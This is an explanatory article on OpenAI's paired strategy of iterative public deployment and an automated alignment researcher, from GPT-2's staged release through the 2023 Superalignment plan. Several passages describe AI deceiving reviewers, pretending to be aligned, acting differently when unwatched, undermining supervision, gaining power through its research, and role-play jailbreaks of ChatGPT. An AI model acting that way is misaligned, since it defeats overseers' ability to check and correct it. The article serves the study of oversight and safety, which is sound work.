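# How OpenAI paired public deployment with plans for automated alignment research

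## How OpenAI came to treat public release as part of safety, 2019 to early 2023

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Its stated purpose is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work at least as well as a person, and to ensure that everyone benefits from it. From 2022, the company's public plan for doing this safely had two parts. One was iterative deployment, which meant releasing increasingly capable models and using the lessons of each to make the next one safer. The other was to build AI that could do the research needed to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI formed the Superalignment team to build this AI researcher in July 2023 and dissolved the team in May 2024.

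Public release became part of OpenAI's plan before automated alignment research did. The release part began, oddly, with GPT-2, which is famous as the model OpenAI would not release. Four years later, the company was describing real-world use as a critical component of making AI systems safer.

### Alignment, and training on human feedback

Developers build a language model by showing a neural network a huge amount of text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next word well. This training doesn't reward helpfulness, so the model may respond to a question with more questions, since web pages often list questions together. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, and to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues observed in *Training language models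 to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that making a model bigger does not inherently make it better at following its user's intent.

They were OpenAI's alignment researchers, and their remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. They started from GPT-3, a model OpenAI had built in 2020, and went through three stages:

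1. Forty contractors, whom OpenAI had picked with a screening test, wrote good answers to prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For a larger set of 33,000 prompts, the model produced several answers each and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, which takes an answer and returns a number: a prediction of how much a contractor would like it.
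3. The language model answered 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

The reward model stands in for the contractors in the last stage, so nobody has to read the answers. Developers can repeat the ranking and scoring, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers each time.

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer should have drawn only on supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about a quarter less toxic output than GPT-3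 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it did not improve significantly on two standard tests of social bias.

This procedure depends entirely on people's opinions of outputs. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result matches the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, rather than "human values" in general. A harder problem is that if contractors cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one that reads well, the training favours whatever reads well. This hardly matters for a short story about a bear at the beach, one of the paper's sample tasks, but it matters a good deal for ten thousand lines of code. A system more capable than its supervisors could produce work that none of them can check.

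People can be poor judges even of simple text. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, from August 2019, includes a study by researchers at Cornell University in which 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible. The figure for real New York Times articles was 83 percent. (A person had chosen some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would.)

### GPT-2: a refusal that became a timetable

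OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write a page of coherent prose, though it made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it withheld the full model and released a smaller one with 117 million parameters. The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

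Many researchers disagreed with OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* acknowledged that misuse was a real concern but still urged publication. Others dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

In May 2019 OpenAI replaced its refusal to release the full GPT-2 model with what it called staged release. It would release progressively larger versions, with time between them for people to study the effects. It released a model with 345 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Selected partners in AI and security research got the larger versions earlier. OpenAI explained in its August report, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version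 of GPT-2 language model*, that it wanted to use findings from smaller models "to inform the actions taken with larger ones".

By the time of its *GPT-2 1.5B release* in November, OpenAI had evidence for and against releasing the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company judged too low to rely on by itself. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Cornell researchers had also asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the scores rose with model size from 6.07 to 6.72 to 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small last increase, between the already public 774-million-parameter model and the full one, made it more inclined to release.

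It is hard to say how much the nine-month delay achieved. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the delay did not stop determined groups from getting the technology. Vanya Cohen, who had built an open copy, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in a staged release of a model that others could copy so easily, but thought the precedent might matter. The finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" is also weak, because anyone can download a model and run it in private. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of all threats.

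### GPT-3 and InstructGPT: release with a switch

OpenAI changed its release method with GPT-3. In June 2020 it opened an application programming interface (API), a service through which outside developers send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get text back. The company keeps the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for preferring this to open publication. Selling access would pay for research, including safety research. The models were too large for most small organisations to run. The company could also respond to misuse by withdrawing access, which it could not do once the weights were in circulation.

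The controls were tight at first. OpenAI began with a private beta and reviewed each application before it went live, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the developer would handle abuse. It promised to cut off anyone who used the service for harassment, spam or deception. The API also let OpenAI see how people were using the model, whereas with GPT-2 it had to look for signs of misuse in the outside world.

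Revenue was first on the list of reasons, and from this point OpenAI had both safety and business reasons for release. That makes it hard to know how much the safety reasons influenced its decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the policy is mainly a business decision, which the safety case happens to support for now.

*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022), by Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, announced that the InstructGPT models would be the default on the API. This was the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to its product. The research had also used data from the product. At first, contractors had to make up prompts because people rarely typed plain instructions into the original GPT-3. In January 2021, OpenAI gave customers an early version of InstructGPT,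 with a notice that the company might train on what they typed. Most of the prompts used for the later models came from those customers.

Ouyang and colleagues had some evidence that training on customers' prompts made a difference. They also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, and compared the results on real customers' prompts. InstructGPT's answers beat those of a common baseline 73 percent of the time, while the models trained on academic tasks did so 27 and 30 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat favored InstructGPT, which had trained on the same kind of prompt. But the product had to handle customers' prompts, and the academic collections represented them badly.

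### Three claims for release

OpenAI's case for treating public release as part of safety rests on three claims: some failures show only in real use, society needs time to adapt, and many small steps are safer than one large one. The fullest early statement of the case is OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published in March 2022 with the policy researcher Miles Brundage as first author and Leike among the co-authors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* that the company had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and offered its models free in most of the world. In February 2023, OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* tied gradual release to the company's hopes for AGI. That April, its *Our approach to AI safety* defended release to a new audience, a public that could already use ChatGPT.

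Some failures show up only in real use. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and the 2022 post has the best examples. The company had built its rules and detection systems around the dangers that research had led it to expect, such as political disinformation from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model. It went on to stop hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI changed its detection work in response.

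OpenAI had also capped the length of its model's outputs because past influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study of longer outputs showed that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI came to suspect instead that short posts, which amplify misleading content, were the greater risk.

By its own account, OpenAI had foreseen some of this misuse and misjudged only how common it would be. The lesson is modest, but OpenAI could not have learned it in a laboratory, because tests before release don't show how many people will want to misuse a system in a given way. Outsiders have to take the account on trust, since OpenAI published no breakdown of the cases and said only that it was exploring ways to share statistics.

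One argument for release was that society needs time to adapt to AI, and that people, firms and governments adjust by meeting it in weak forms first. OpenAI's example came from its API, where it saw large productivity gains in tasks such as copywriting and summarising, which sometimes displaced jobs and sometimes created them. In March 2022 it responded by publishing a research agenda on how Codex would affect the labour market and inviting outside economists and others to take part.

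This is weak support for the claim, because a research agenda is not an adaptation and OpenAI admitted that it lacked a good understanding of the net effects. Release can also use up the time it is meant to provide, a problem that the misuse examples don't have. Mowshowitz describes ChatGPT as a starting gun and says it brought far more money and attention into AI and made OpenAI a product company. If he is right, giving the public an early look at the technology also sped up its development. Whether society benefited overall depends on which effect was larger, and nobody has measured either.

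Many small steps are safer than one large one because, if each model resembles the last, developers can use what they learn from the model in use to fix the next. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the clearest case. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, three months before ChatGPT came out, but OpenAI did not release it until March 2023. During ChatGPT's first months, users flagged wrong answers, and these reports became a main source of data for making GPT-4 more accurate. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4 became 40 percent more likely than its predecessor to produce factual content. Since most of GPT-4's training was already over, the corrections must have been made during the months of adjustment before its release. OpenAI learned a similar lesson about training data from GPT-3. It had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic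 text out of the data less aggressively than it might have, and it put more effort into filtering for later models.

A small step in capability can still greatly widen access, as ChatGPT did. Developers had been building on GPT-3 models for more than two years before the general public got a free chatbot. Capability may also jump between releases. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said in an interview for Nolan (2025), *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often with minor changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ a great deal from anything it had deployed before.

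### Failures that people can notice and survive

OpenAI could learn from a release only if somebody could see what went wrong and the company was still there afterwards to fix it. Spam, racist role-play and wrong facts all met both conditions.

ChatGPT's users could flag only the errors they recognised, so the corrections that went into GPT-4 depended on the same human judgement as RLHF does. Where people cannot tell that an answer is wrong, a hundred million users will not help much more than forty contractors. Deliberate misuse is also hard to detect because the people responsible hide it. In the 2022 post, OpenAI asked what kinds of safety incidents it might still be failing to detect, and did not claim to know.

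An API also makes failures much easier to survive. In a comment to a US government agency on open model weights, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, and OpenAI would have had no way to stop them. But cutting off access only prevents further harm and doesn't undo the harm already done. That is good enough for spam, but it would not be if a model helped someone cause mass casualties or slipped out of its developers' control, because the first such failure might leave no chance to apply the lesson. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them.

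OpenAI has accepted a version of this. In 2023 it wrote that making a system safe might sometimes take longer than the six months it had spent on GPT-4. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in early 2025, went further and said a future model's risks might be unacceptable even relative to its benefits. The company might then test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only things the AI had made. The policy therefore allows exceptions, and its effect depends on how much evidence of danger OpenAI requires before making one.

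### The argument over what GPT-2 had been

That 2025 document also retold the story of GPT-2, and Brundage, who had by then left OpenAI, objected in public.

By its own account, OpenAI used to imagine AGI as a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing ones. On that view, developers could only practice for the moment, and "safety lessons come from treating the systems of today with outsized caution". OpenAI gave its withholding of GPT-2 as the example. OpenAI said it adopted iterative deployment because it had come to see the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, where the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

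Brundage described no such change. He wrote that GPT-2's release "was 100% consistent and foreshadowed OpenAI's current philosophy of iterative deployment". He said the company had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution. None of this caution, he added, came from a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

Documents from the time mostly support his account, and he contributed to several of them, including the May 2019 update that introduced staged release. The dangers OpenAI listed in 2019 were fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing, all ordinary abuses of a text generator. OpenAI had itself given a similar account in its 2024 comment, a year before the dispute. It presented GPT-2's staged release and GPT-3's API as successive answers to the question of how to deploy a new model, then praised iterative deployment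 based on that experience.

There is a little evidence against this reading. The staged release began three months after the refusal, so "incrementally" describes 2019 as a whole better than it describes the February announcement. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that if the field ever built AGI, it would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. That does sound like rehearsal, but it doesn't assume that AGI will arrive suddenly, which is the part Brundage denied.

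His larger complaint was about the burden of proof. He read the new account as setting a standard under which concerns are alarmist and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger justifies acting on them, "otherwise, just keep shipping". This interpretation rests on the document's tone, and one sentence in the document weighs against it: "The best time to act is before risks fully materialize". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. But its choice of GPT-2 as an example gives some support to his interpretation. A company that remembers its handling of GPT-2 as too cautious will conclude that the worry was misplaced, even though in February 2019 people knew only that the effects were uncertain. Mowshowitz, who supports iterative deployment for present models, makes the same point about hindsight and adds that the method is good only if its users also rely on it to work out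 when to stop.

The GPT-2 release had a loose stopping rule. In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. In its posts of March 2022 and April 2023, OpenAI named no result that would lead it to hold back the next model. It later addressed when to hold back a model in its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to measured levels of dangerous capability.

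## The plan for an automated alignment researcher, 2022 to July 2023

OpenAI could learn from releasing its systems only when someone noticed a failure, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment team, expected AI systems to outgrow people's ability to check them. In March 2022 he proposed a way around this in "A minimal viable product for alignment", an essay on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He suggested that people might never solve the whole alignment problem by themselves, but might not need to. They could build an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up alignment research, then use it to work out how to align more capable systems.

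"Minimal viable product" is a start-up term for the simplest version of a product that is still useful. Leike's version would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because software can work faster than people and try many things at once. He wondered what the best of a hundred, or a million, alignment ideas from a future language model would look like. He also wanted to automate the research because his team had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and researchers are hard to find. If software could do alignment research, a company could make more progress by buying more compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models.

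### OpenAI adopts the idea

By August 2022, automating alignment research was OpenAI's official strategy. Its *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Jan Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, divided the work into three stages: train AI on human feedback, train AI to help people evaluate AI, and train AI to do alignment research.

OpenAI had already put the human feedback stage into practice with InstructGPT. Training it took only about 20,000 hours of people's time and less than 2 percent of the compute used for GPT-3's original training. OpenAI also learned from releasing it that some customers found it much less creative than the original model, which the company had not noticed from public benchmarks. But OpenAI did not expect human feedback to be enough for AGI, because people might be unable to judge AGI's work.

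The remedy was scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people judge AI work that they could not judge reliably alone. OpenAI had some early versions. A person who hasn't read a book cannot quickly tell whether a summary is accurate, so one model supplied summaries of each chapter to check against. Another browsed the web and attached quotes and links to its answers. A third wrote criticisms of its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50 percent more flaws on average. The criticisms helped even with summaries that people had deliberately made plausible but wrong. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), Leike called the effect surprisingly strong for a task that isn't hard for people, though he allowed that the contractors looking for flaws might not have been very careful.

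No model could yet do alignment research. OpenAI thought language models would suit the work because they had learned a lot about human values from the internet, and because much of the work is reading and writing text or code. The company also hoped to keep the system narrow. It could match people in the relevant fields while remaining worse at most other things, and it would not need unrestricted internet access. Leike added in December that the system could do without lasting memory or long-term goals, and that developers might damage its knowledge of unrelated subjects as a precaution.

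### Is judging research easier than producing it?

Under this plan, AI produces most of the research and people judge which of it is good. OpenAI said it believed evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, and almost everything else in the plan depends on that being true.

Leike's December essay contains the fullest defence of the idea that work is easier to evaluate than to produce. He points out that most people can compare two smartphones but very few can build one, that football fans can see who is playing well, and that a company can usually tell whether an employee is any good without redoing their work. In computer science, many puzzles have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that this difference is fundamental.

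Leike's closest comparison was with academic research. By his estimate, a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviewers might spend 12 hours on it in total. Yet when the conference gave the same papers to separate committees, they made the same decision on 77 percent of them. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because the conference rejects most papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 62 percent of the time. The reviewers did well better than that with about a hundredth of the effort it took to write the papers. As Leike acknowledged, they were judging which papers belonged in NeurIPS, which isn't the same as judging which ones advanced human knowledge.

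He also gave counterexamples. Signing your name is easier than judging whether a scribble is your signature. When he used this example in a February 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, someone in the audience pointed out that digital signatures work the other way, because they are very hard to produce without the secret key but anyone can verify them. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test the pills without a laboratory, so the market fills up with bad ones. Alignment research could turn out to be hard to evaluate, like supplements, rather than easy to evaluate, like smartphones.

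Leike's fallback argument was that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, human researchers would be stuck too, because anyone who found a solution would be unable to convince the rest. This is a fair point, but a misaligned AI might try to deceive its reviewers, which human researchers usually don't do. Leike accepted that deliberately deceptive work could be much harder to judge. For example, someone can plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the code. If reviewers also feared that a program might break out of its test environment, they could not run it to test it, and Leike thought it might then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch. *Can we safely automate alignment research* later argued that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate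 than others, so the premise that judging is easier than producing may hold for only some parts of the field.

### How an AI critic would help someone check code

Suppose a model has written ten thousand lines of code for a hospital's records system. The function that deletes old records compares dates as text, so it ranks the 9th of the month after the 10th. The program passes its tests because none of them uses a date before the 10th. A reviewer working alone would have to check every line equally closely and would probably miss the mistake.

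A second model, called a critic, can help her. Its training rewards it for finding faults in the first model's work. For example, it might flag the function on line 6,204 for comparing dates as text, which will sometimes delete the wrong records. She checks that line in a few minutes, confirms the bug and lowers her rating of the code. Her rating then feeds into the same kind of training that produced InstructGPT, so the coding model learns from a mistake she would not have found without the critic.

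The critic also needs training, but it is easier to supervise because a criticism is short and either valid or not. Leike told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that developers could train the critic with ordinary RLHF and then use it to evaluate the harder task. A person with a good critic can supervise a more capable model, which can then become a better assistant for the next round. This process is called recursive reward modelling, and it was the main version of scalable oversight that OpenAI was pursuing in 2022.

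A critic is not much use if it can detect a bug and fails to mention it. Leike explained a way to measure this in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023):

1. Someone takes a piece of code and adds a subtle bug.
2. Researchers show a reviewer either the original or the altered version, chosen at random, and ask whether it has a bug. Comparing reviewers who have the critic with reviewers who don't shows how much it helps.
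3. Researchers train a copy of the model to tell the two versions apart. Its success rate is an estimate of what the model is able to detect.
4. They compare this with how often the model mentions the bug when they ask it for a criticism.

Leike's team called the difference between the last two numbers the discriminator-critique gap. A large gap would mean that the model can detect problems that its criticisms leave out. In December 2022 Leike reported that the gap in OpenAI's experiments was surprisingly small, but he worried that it did not shrink as models got bigger. The method needs no answer key from experts, which makes it useful in a field where nobody could write one because experts disagree about what good work looks like.

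People also need some knowledge of their own to use AI help. OpenAI had tried giving non-programmers an assistant for finding problems in code, but they did not know how to ask it the right questions. Filan raised a more basic worry. If people reward the critic for criticisms that convince them, training might produce a critic that is good at sounding right, and the tool meant to fix this weakness of RLHF would share it. Leike called this a valid concern. He thought the team could measure the problem by deliberately building a deceptive model and seeing whether the oversight caught it.

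### The July 2023 announcement

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to pursue the idea and set a deadline. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said the new Superalignment team would be led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist. Their goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the wider alignment problem. The team had about 20 people, and Leike told Filan that it would probably never exceed a hundred, because it would grow by adding millions of virtual colleagues.

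ChatGPT's success had meanwhile changed who did alignment work at OpenAI. In 2022 half of Leike's team had worked on the company's current models and half on problems that did not exist yet. Once ChatGPT became a big product, the work on current models moved to other teams, and Leike estimated that it grew to involve more than a hundred people. The Superalignment team kept working on future problems, now focusing on superhuman models. Leike expected the two groups to stay in touch, and he said one test of his team's methods would be whether they helped to align GPT-5.

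He expected AI to take over types of task rather than replace his researchers one at a time. Some of these tasks, such as coding and running experiments, are common to all machine learning, and he expected the industry to automate them anyway. His team would focus on tasks specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight.

Leike wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 percent of the work because the share left to people limits total output. If people must still do a fraction *s* of the work, and their time is the bottleneck, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/*s*. Automating 90 percent of the work allows ten times the output, 99 percent a hundred times, and 99.9 percent a thousand times. Checking the AI's work also takes human time. At Leike's own rate for conference papers, 12 hours of review per 1,000 hours of work, reviewing everything would limit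 the gain to about eighty times. To go beyond that, people would have to hand much of the checking to AI as well.

Filan asked how a system could plan research without pursuing its own long-term goals, since such goals might make it dangerous. Leike proposed breaking the work into small pieces, such as writing the code for an experiment or suggesting what to do after a paper, and combining the results. People would reward a suggestion if it looked like a good direction now, without waiting years to see whether it worked. He admitted that training the system on final results might make it more capable. But he thought OpenAI could accept the inefficiency, because an internal research tool doesn't have to compete with other companies' products.

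### Training, validation and a stress test

Before relying on such a researcher, OpenAI had to align it and check whether the alignment had worked. The announcement set out a training method, a way to validate the resulting model, and a test of the whole process.

In training, scalable oversight would supply the feedback on work that people could check with help. In a discussion of *Introducing Superalignment* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who was apparently on the team expected it to do much of "the heavy lifting". But people can't check everything, so the team also had to know how a model behaves on unsupervised tasks. This depends on generalization, which is whether what a model learns in training carries over to new situations.

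Leike had changed his mind about relying on generalization. In December 2022 he wrote that developers should try hard to avoid it, because without evaluating a system's work they would be "flying blind". By July 2023 he was asking what would be possible if developers understood generalization, a question he said Sutskever had often raised. The evidence from released models was mixed. InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages although nearly all its training examples were in English, but it might answer a German request for a summary in English. ChatGPT's training to refuse requests for help with crimes generalized poorly, and users got around it by asking the model to play a role. Leike said he didn't know why one had worked and the other hadn't, and he didn't think anyone did.

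A group under Collin Burns had started to study the question with data sets that already had answers. They counted a problem as easy if a small model got it right, then looked for ways to make a large model more accurate on the whole set. This work led to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization*, which tested whether a strong model could learn well from a weaker model's flawed labels.

An aligned model and one that only pretends to be aligned can behave identically while people are watching. Leike therefore wanted to validate alignment with tests that were not used in training. He told Wiblin that a model trained on the tests could easily pass them all without being aligned more broadly.

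OpenAI planned to automate both the search for situations in which the model behaved badly and the search inside the model itself. The second would use interpretability, the study of how a neural network works internally. Researchers can record the activity of every artificial neuron in a model and change any value, but they struggle to say what the activity means because a single neuron often plays a part in many concepts. In an earlier project, Leike's team had found a neuron that responded to text about Canada. He explained that to confirm Canada was the cause, researchers would have to write new text about Canada and about similar subjects, and see when the neuron responded.

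A large model has far too many neurons for people to do this by hand. In early 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 propose an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, and a language model scored the results. Leike conceded that the explanations were generally not very good. He thought researchers might solve alignment without interpretability, and he had no good account of how interpretability alone would solve it, but he valued it as an independent source of evidence. OpenAI had admitted in August 2022 that it was underinvesting in interpretability and in robustness, meaning a model's reliability under unusual or hostile inputs, but by July 2023 the validation step in its plan consisted entirely of work in those two fields.

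Leike also suggested training two automated researchers, one with scalable oversight and the other through generalization. The method used to train one model could then help validate the other, and the two could check each other's answers.

The team also planned to stress test its checks by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into your building without doing any harm. Researchers might give a model a secret but harmless goal, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase, or running a command that does nothing whenever nobody seems to be looking. He ruled out training a model to copy itself out of the company's computers, in case it succeeded.

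The purpose was to find out how hard it is for a model to deceive people consistently. If researchers had to give it many hints before it got past the checks, OpenAI could be more confident that its ordinary models were not already doing so. This evidence would be limited, since a model that researchers trained to deceive might differ from one that became deceptive by accident.

### From the first researcher to its successors

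Leike wrote in December 2022 that the first automated researcher's most urgent job would be to make its successor more aligned than itself. Work on aligning superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than people, would come later.

People would first train and test an automated researcher about as capable as they were. Many copies of it would then develop better ways to train and check models, and people would review these methods with AI help. OpenAI would use the methods that passed review to build a more capable researcher, which would start work on the next one. The plan appeals for much the same reason as releasing models in small steps, which is that nobody has to get from today's systems to superintelligence in one jump. But the lessons would come from people reviewing research, and ChatGPT's users could not help much with that.

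Leike expected the later researchers to do quite different work. Tests can reveal problems in a system, but for something vastly smarter than people, he wanted much more certainty than tests could give. He hoped for mathematical guarantees, perhaps a learning method that researchers could prove safe. He said he did not know what the final solution would look like and doubted that anyone did.

Mistakes could also pass from one generation of AI systems to the next. OpenAI warned in August 2022 that using AI to assist evaluation might amplify even subtle biases in the assistant. Leike added in December that a misaligned automated researcher could use its research to gain power over people, because its ideas would shape the next system. He wanted people to scrutinise its work closely for that reason, and to stay in control even when they could follow only the broad outline of what it was doing.

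### The deadline and the definition of success

OpenAI's stated goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years, by mid-2027. Under the rough timetable Leike gave Filan, the team should know by mid-2025 which techniques would align the automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do. It should have more or less finished the researcher by mid-2026, leaving a year to use it on superintelligence alignment.

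A commenter in the LessWrong discussion claimed to have heard from an OpenAI insider that the four-year goal was only to build the human-level researcher. Filan asked Leike about this, and Leike said that the researcher was just a means and that the deadline also covered superintelligence.

The timetable depended on progress that the team did not control. The team had already tried to use GPT-4 for alignment research and found it "just not very useful", in Leike's words. If models stayed too weak, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. In what he admitted was "a pretty high-level answer", Leike said that if capable models arrived on time but the methods for aligning them were not ready, OpenAI would have to tell the public that it had missed its goal and look for more time or a better approach.

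In the announcement's footnotes, OpenAI said it aimed at superintelligence instead of AGI to stress "a much higher capability level". It was also very unsure how fast AI would develop, so it chose the harder target. If progress were fast, methods that worked only for AGI would soon be inadequate. OpenAI also warned that future models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training, which models at the time could not do.

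Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually work at 85 percent, up from about 60 percent a year earlier. A play-money prediction market put the team's chance of succeeding within four years at 15 percent, which he pointed out was a harder test. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" that the plan made the hard parts any easier. Much of Leike's optimism came from how well RLHF had worked on models less capable than people. He had described that success as winning "on easy mode", and he still used the phrase for newer models in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

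OpenAI also said that a successful solution had to include "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community" that the problem was solved. Leike thought this necessary because people find it easy to believe what they have an incentive to believe, and he wanted independent auditors to check his team's work. The standard is demanding but vague, because OpenAI did not say who belonged to this community or how many of them had to agree. Leike had also said that these same experts could not agree on which research directions were promising.

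He most feared a situation in which the experts were split. He imagined a system that was probably aligned and would earn a billion dollars a week, with a few experts still worried and their tests inconclusive. The company might hold it back for a week, and then for another, while the pressure to release it grew. He wanted to get much better at measuring alignment before that happened. In the announcement, OpenAI said only that it hoped the team's findings would let the company and the community "plan appropriately" if the team could not reach a very high level of confidence, and it did not promise to hold anything back in that case.

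## How release and automated alignment were meant to fit together, and the objections

Leike feared the dilemma posed by a model that is probably safe and could earn a billion dollars a week. Only a company that sells AI systems while still working out whether to trust them can face this dilemma. OpenAI had chosen to do both, and its February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes its plans for each.

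OpenAI wrote that it had to "continuously learn and adapt by deploying less powerful versions of the technology", so that it would face fewer situations with only one chance to get things right. For alignment, it planned to use AI to help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models, and in the longer term to help it "come up with new ideas for better alignment techniques". That July it announced a much more ambitious plan, which was to run human-level automated researchers in vast numbers.

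OpenAI did give one argument linking safety research to its main business. It called it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capabilities separately, because "our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models". A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, asked which work this was. It was most likely InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which OpenAI gave elsewhere in the essay as early examples of better-aligned models. This argument supports building and studying capable models, but it does not by itself justify selling them.

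The essay also covers takeoff, the period in which AI goes from the first AGI to something far more capable. OpenAI thought that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. An AI that could invent alignment techniques could probably also speed up AI research in general, and this became one of the main objections to the plan.

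Readers have to infer from this essay, the Superalignment announcement and Leike's interviews how public release would help anyone build an automated alignment researcher. Four connections are plausible: released models could help people oversee their successors, public use could expose failures worth studying, product revenue could pay for compute, and gradual progress could give researchers time to finish their work. In 2025 OpenAI still listed "learning from iterative deployment" and "methods that scale" as separate safety principles.

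### Who did which job

In July 2023 OpenAI said the Superalignment team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. The existing work also covered misuse, disinformation, bias, economic disruption and overreliance on AI. Leike told Wiblin that stopping jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, belonged with the ChatGPT product, not his team.

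The Superalignment team was still supposed to supply methods for OpenAI's products, and in return it would mainly learn whether they worked. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute to superintelligence alignment, and Leike imagined his researchers inventing a method that another team, better at running things at scale, would then use a lot of the compute on. His team could then test whether its methods helped to align GPT-5, as he had described to Filan.

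In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI warned that this news might become less reliable, because assumptions such as "favorable generalization properties during deployment" could break down in future. A company trains a model on a limited set of examples, then releases it to people who ask for many other things. OpenAI had been fairly lucky here, as with InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in German. But a model that behaves well in training could always have learned more than one lesson. Leike's example was a model that writes code and gets marked down whenever a person finds a bug. It might learn to avoid all bugs or only those that people find, and nobody could tell which by looking at the code that people had checked.

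Leike's earlier approach was to avoid the problem by checking a random sample of all cases. If reviewers read a random 1 percent of outputs and the model misbehaves 300 times, the chance that they see at least one case is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If it misbehaves once, the chance is 1 percent. Sampling is therefore good at catching common failures but would probably miss a single disastrous one. It also works only if reviewers recognise the misbehaviour and the model doesn't act differently when it expects a review. A long record of safe public use has the same limits.

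### Today's model as tomorrow's assistant

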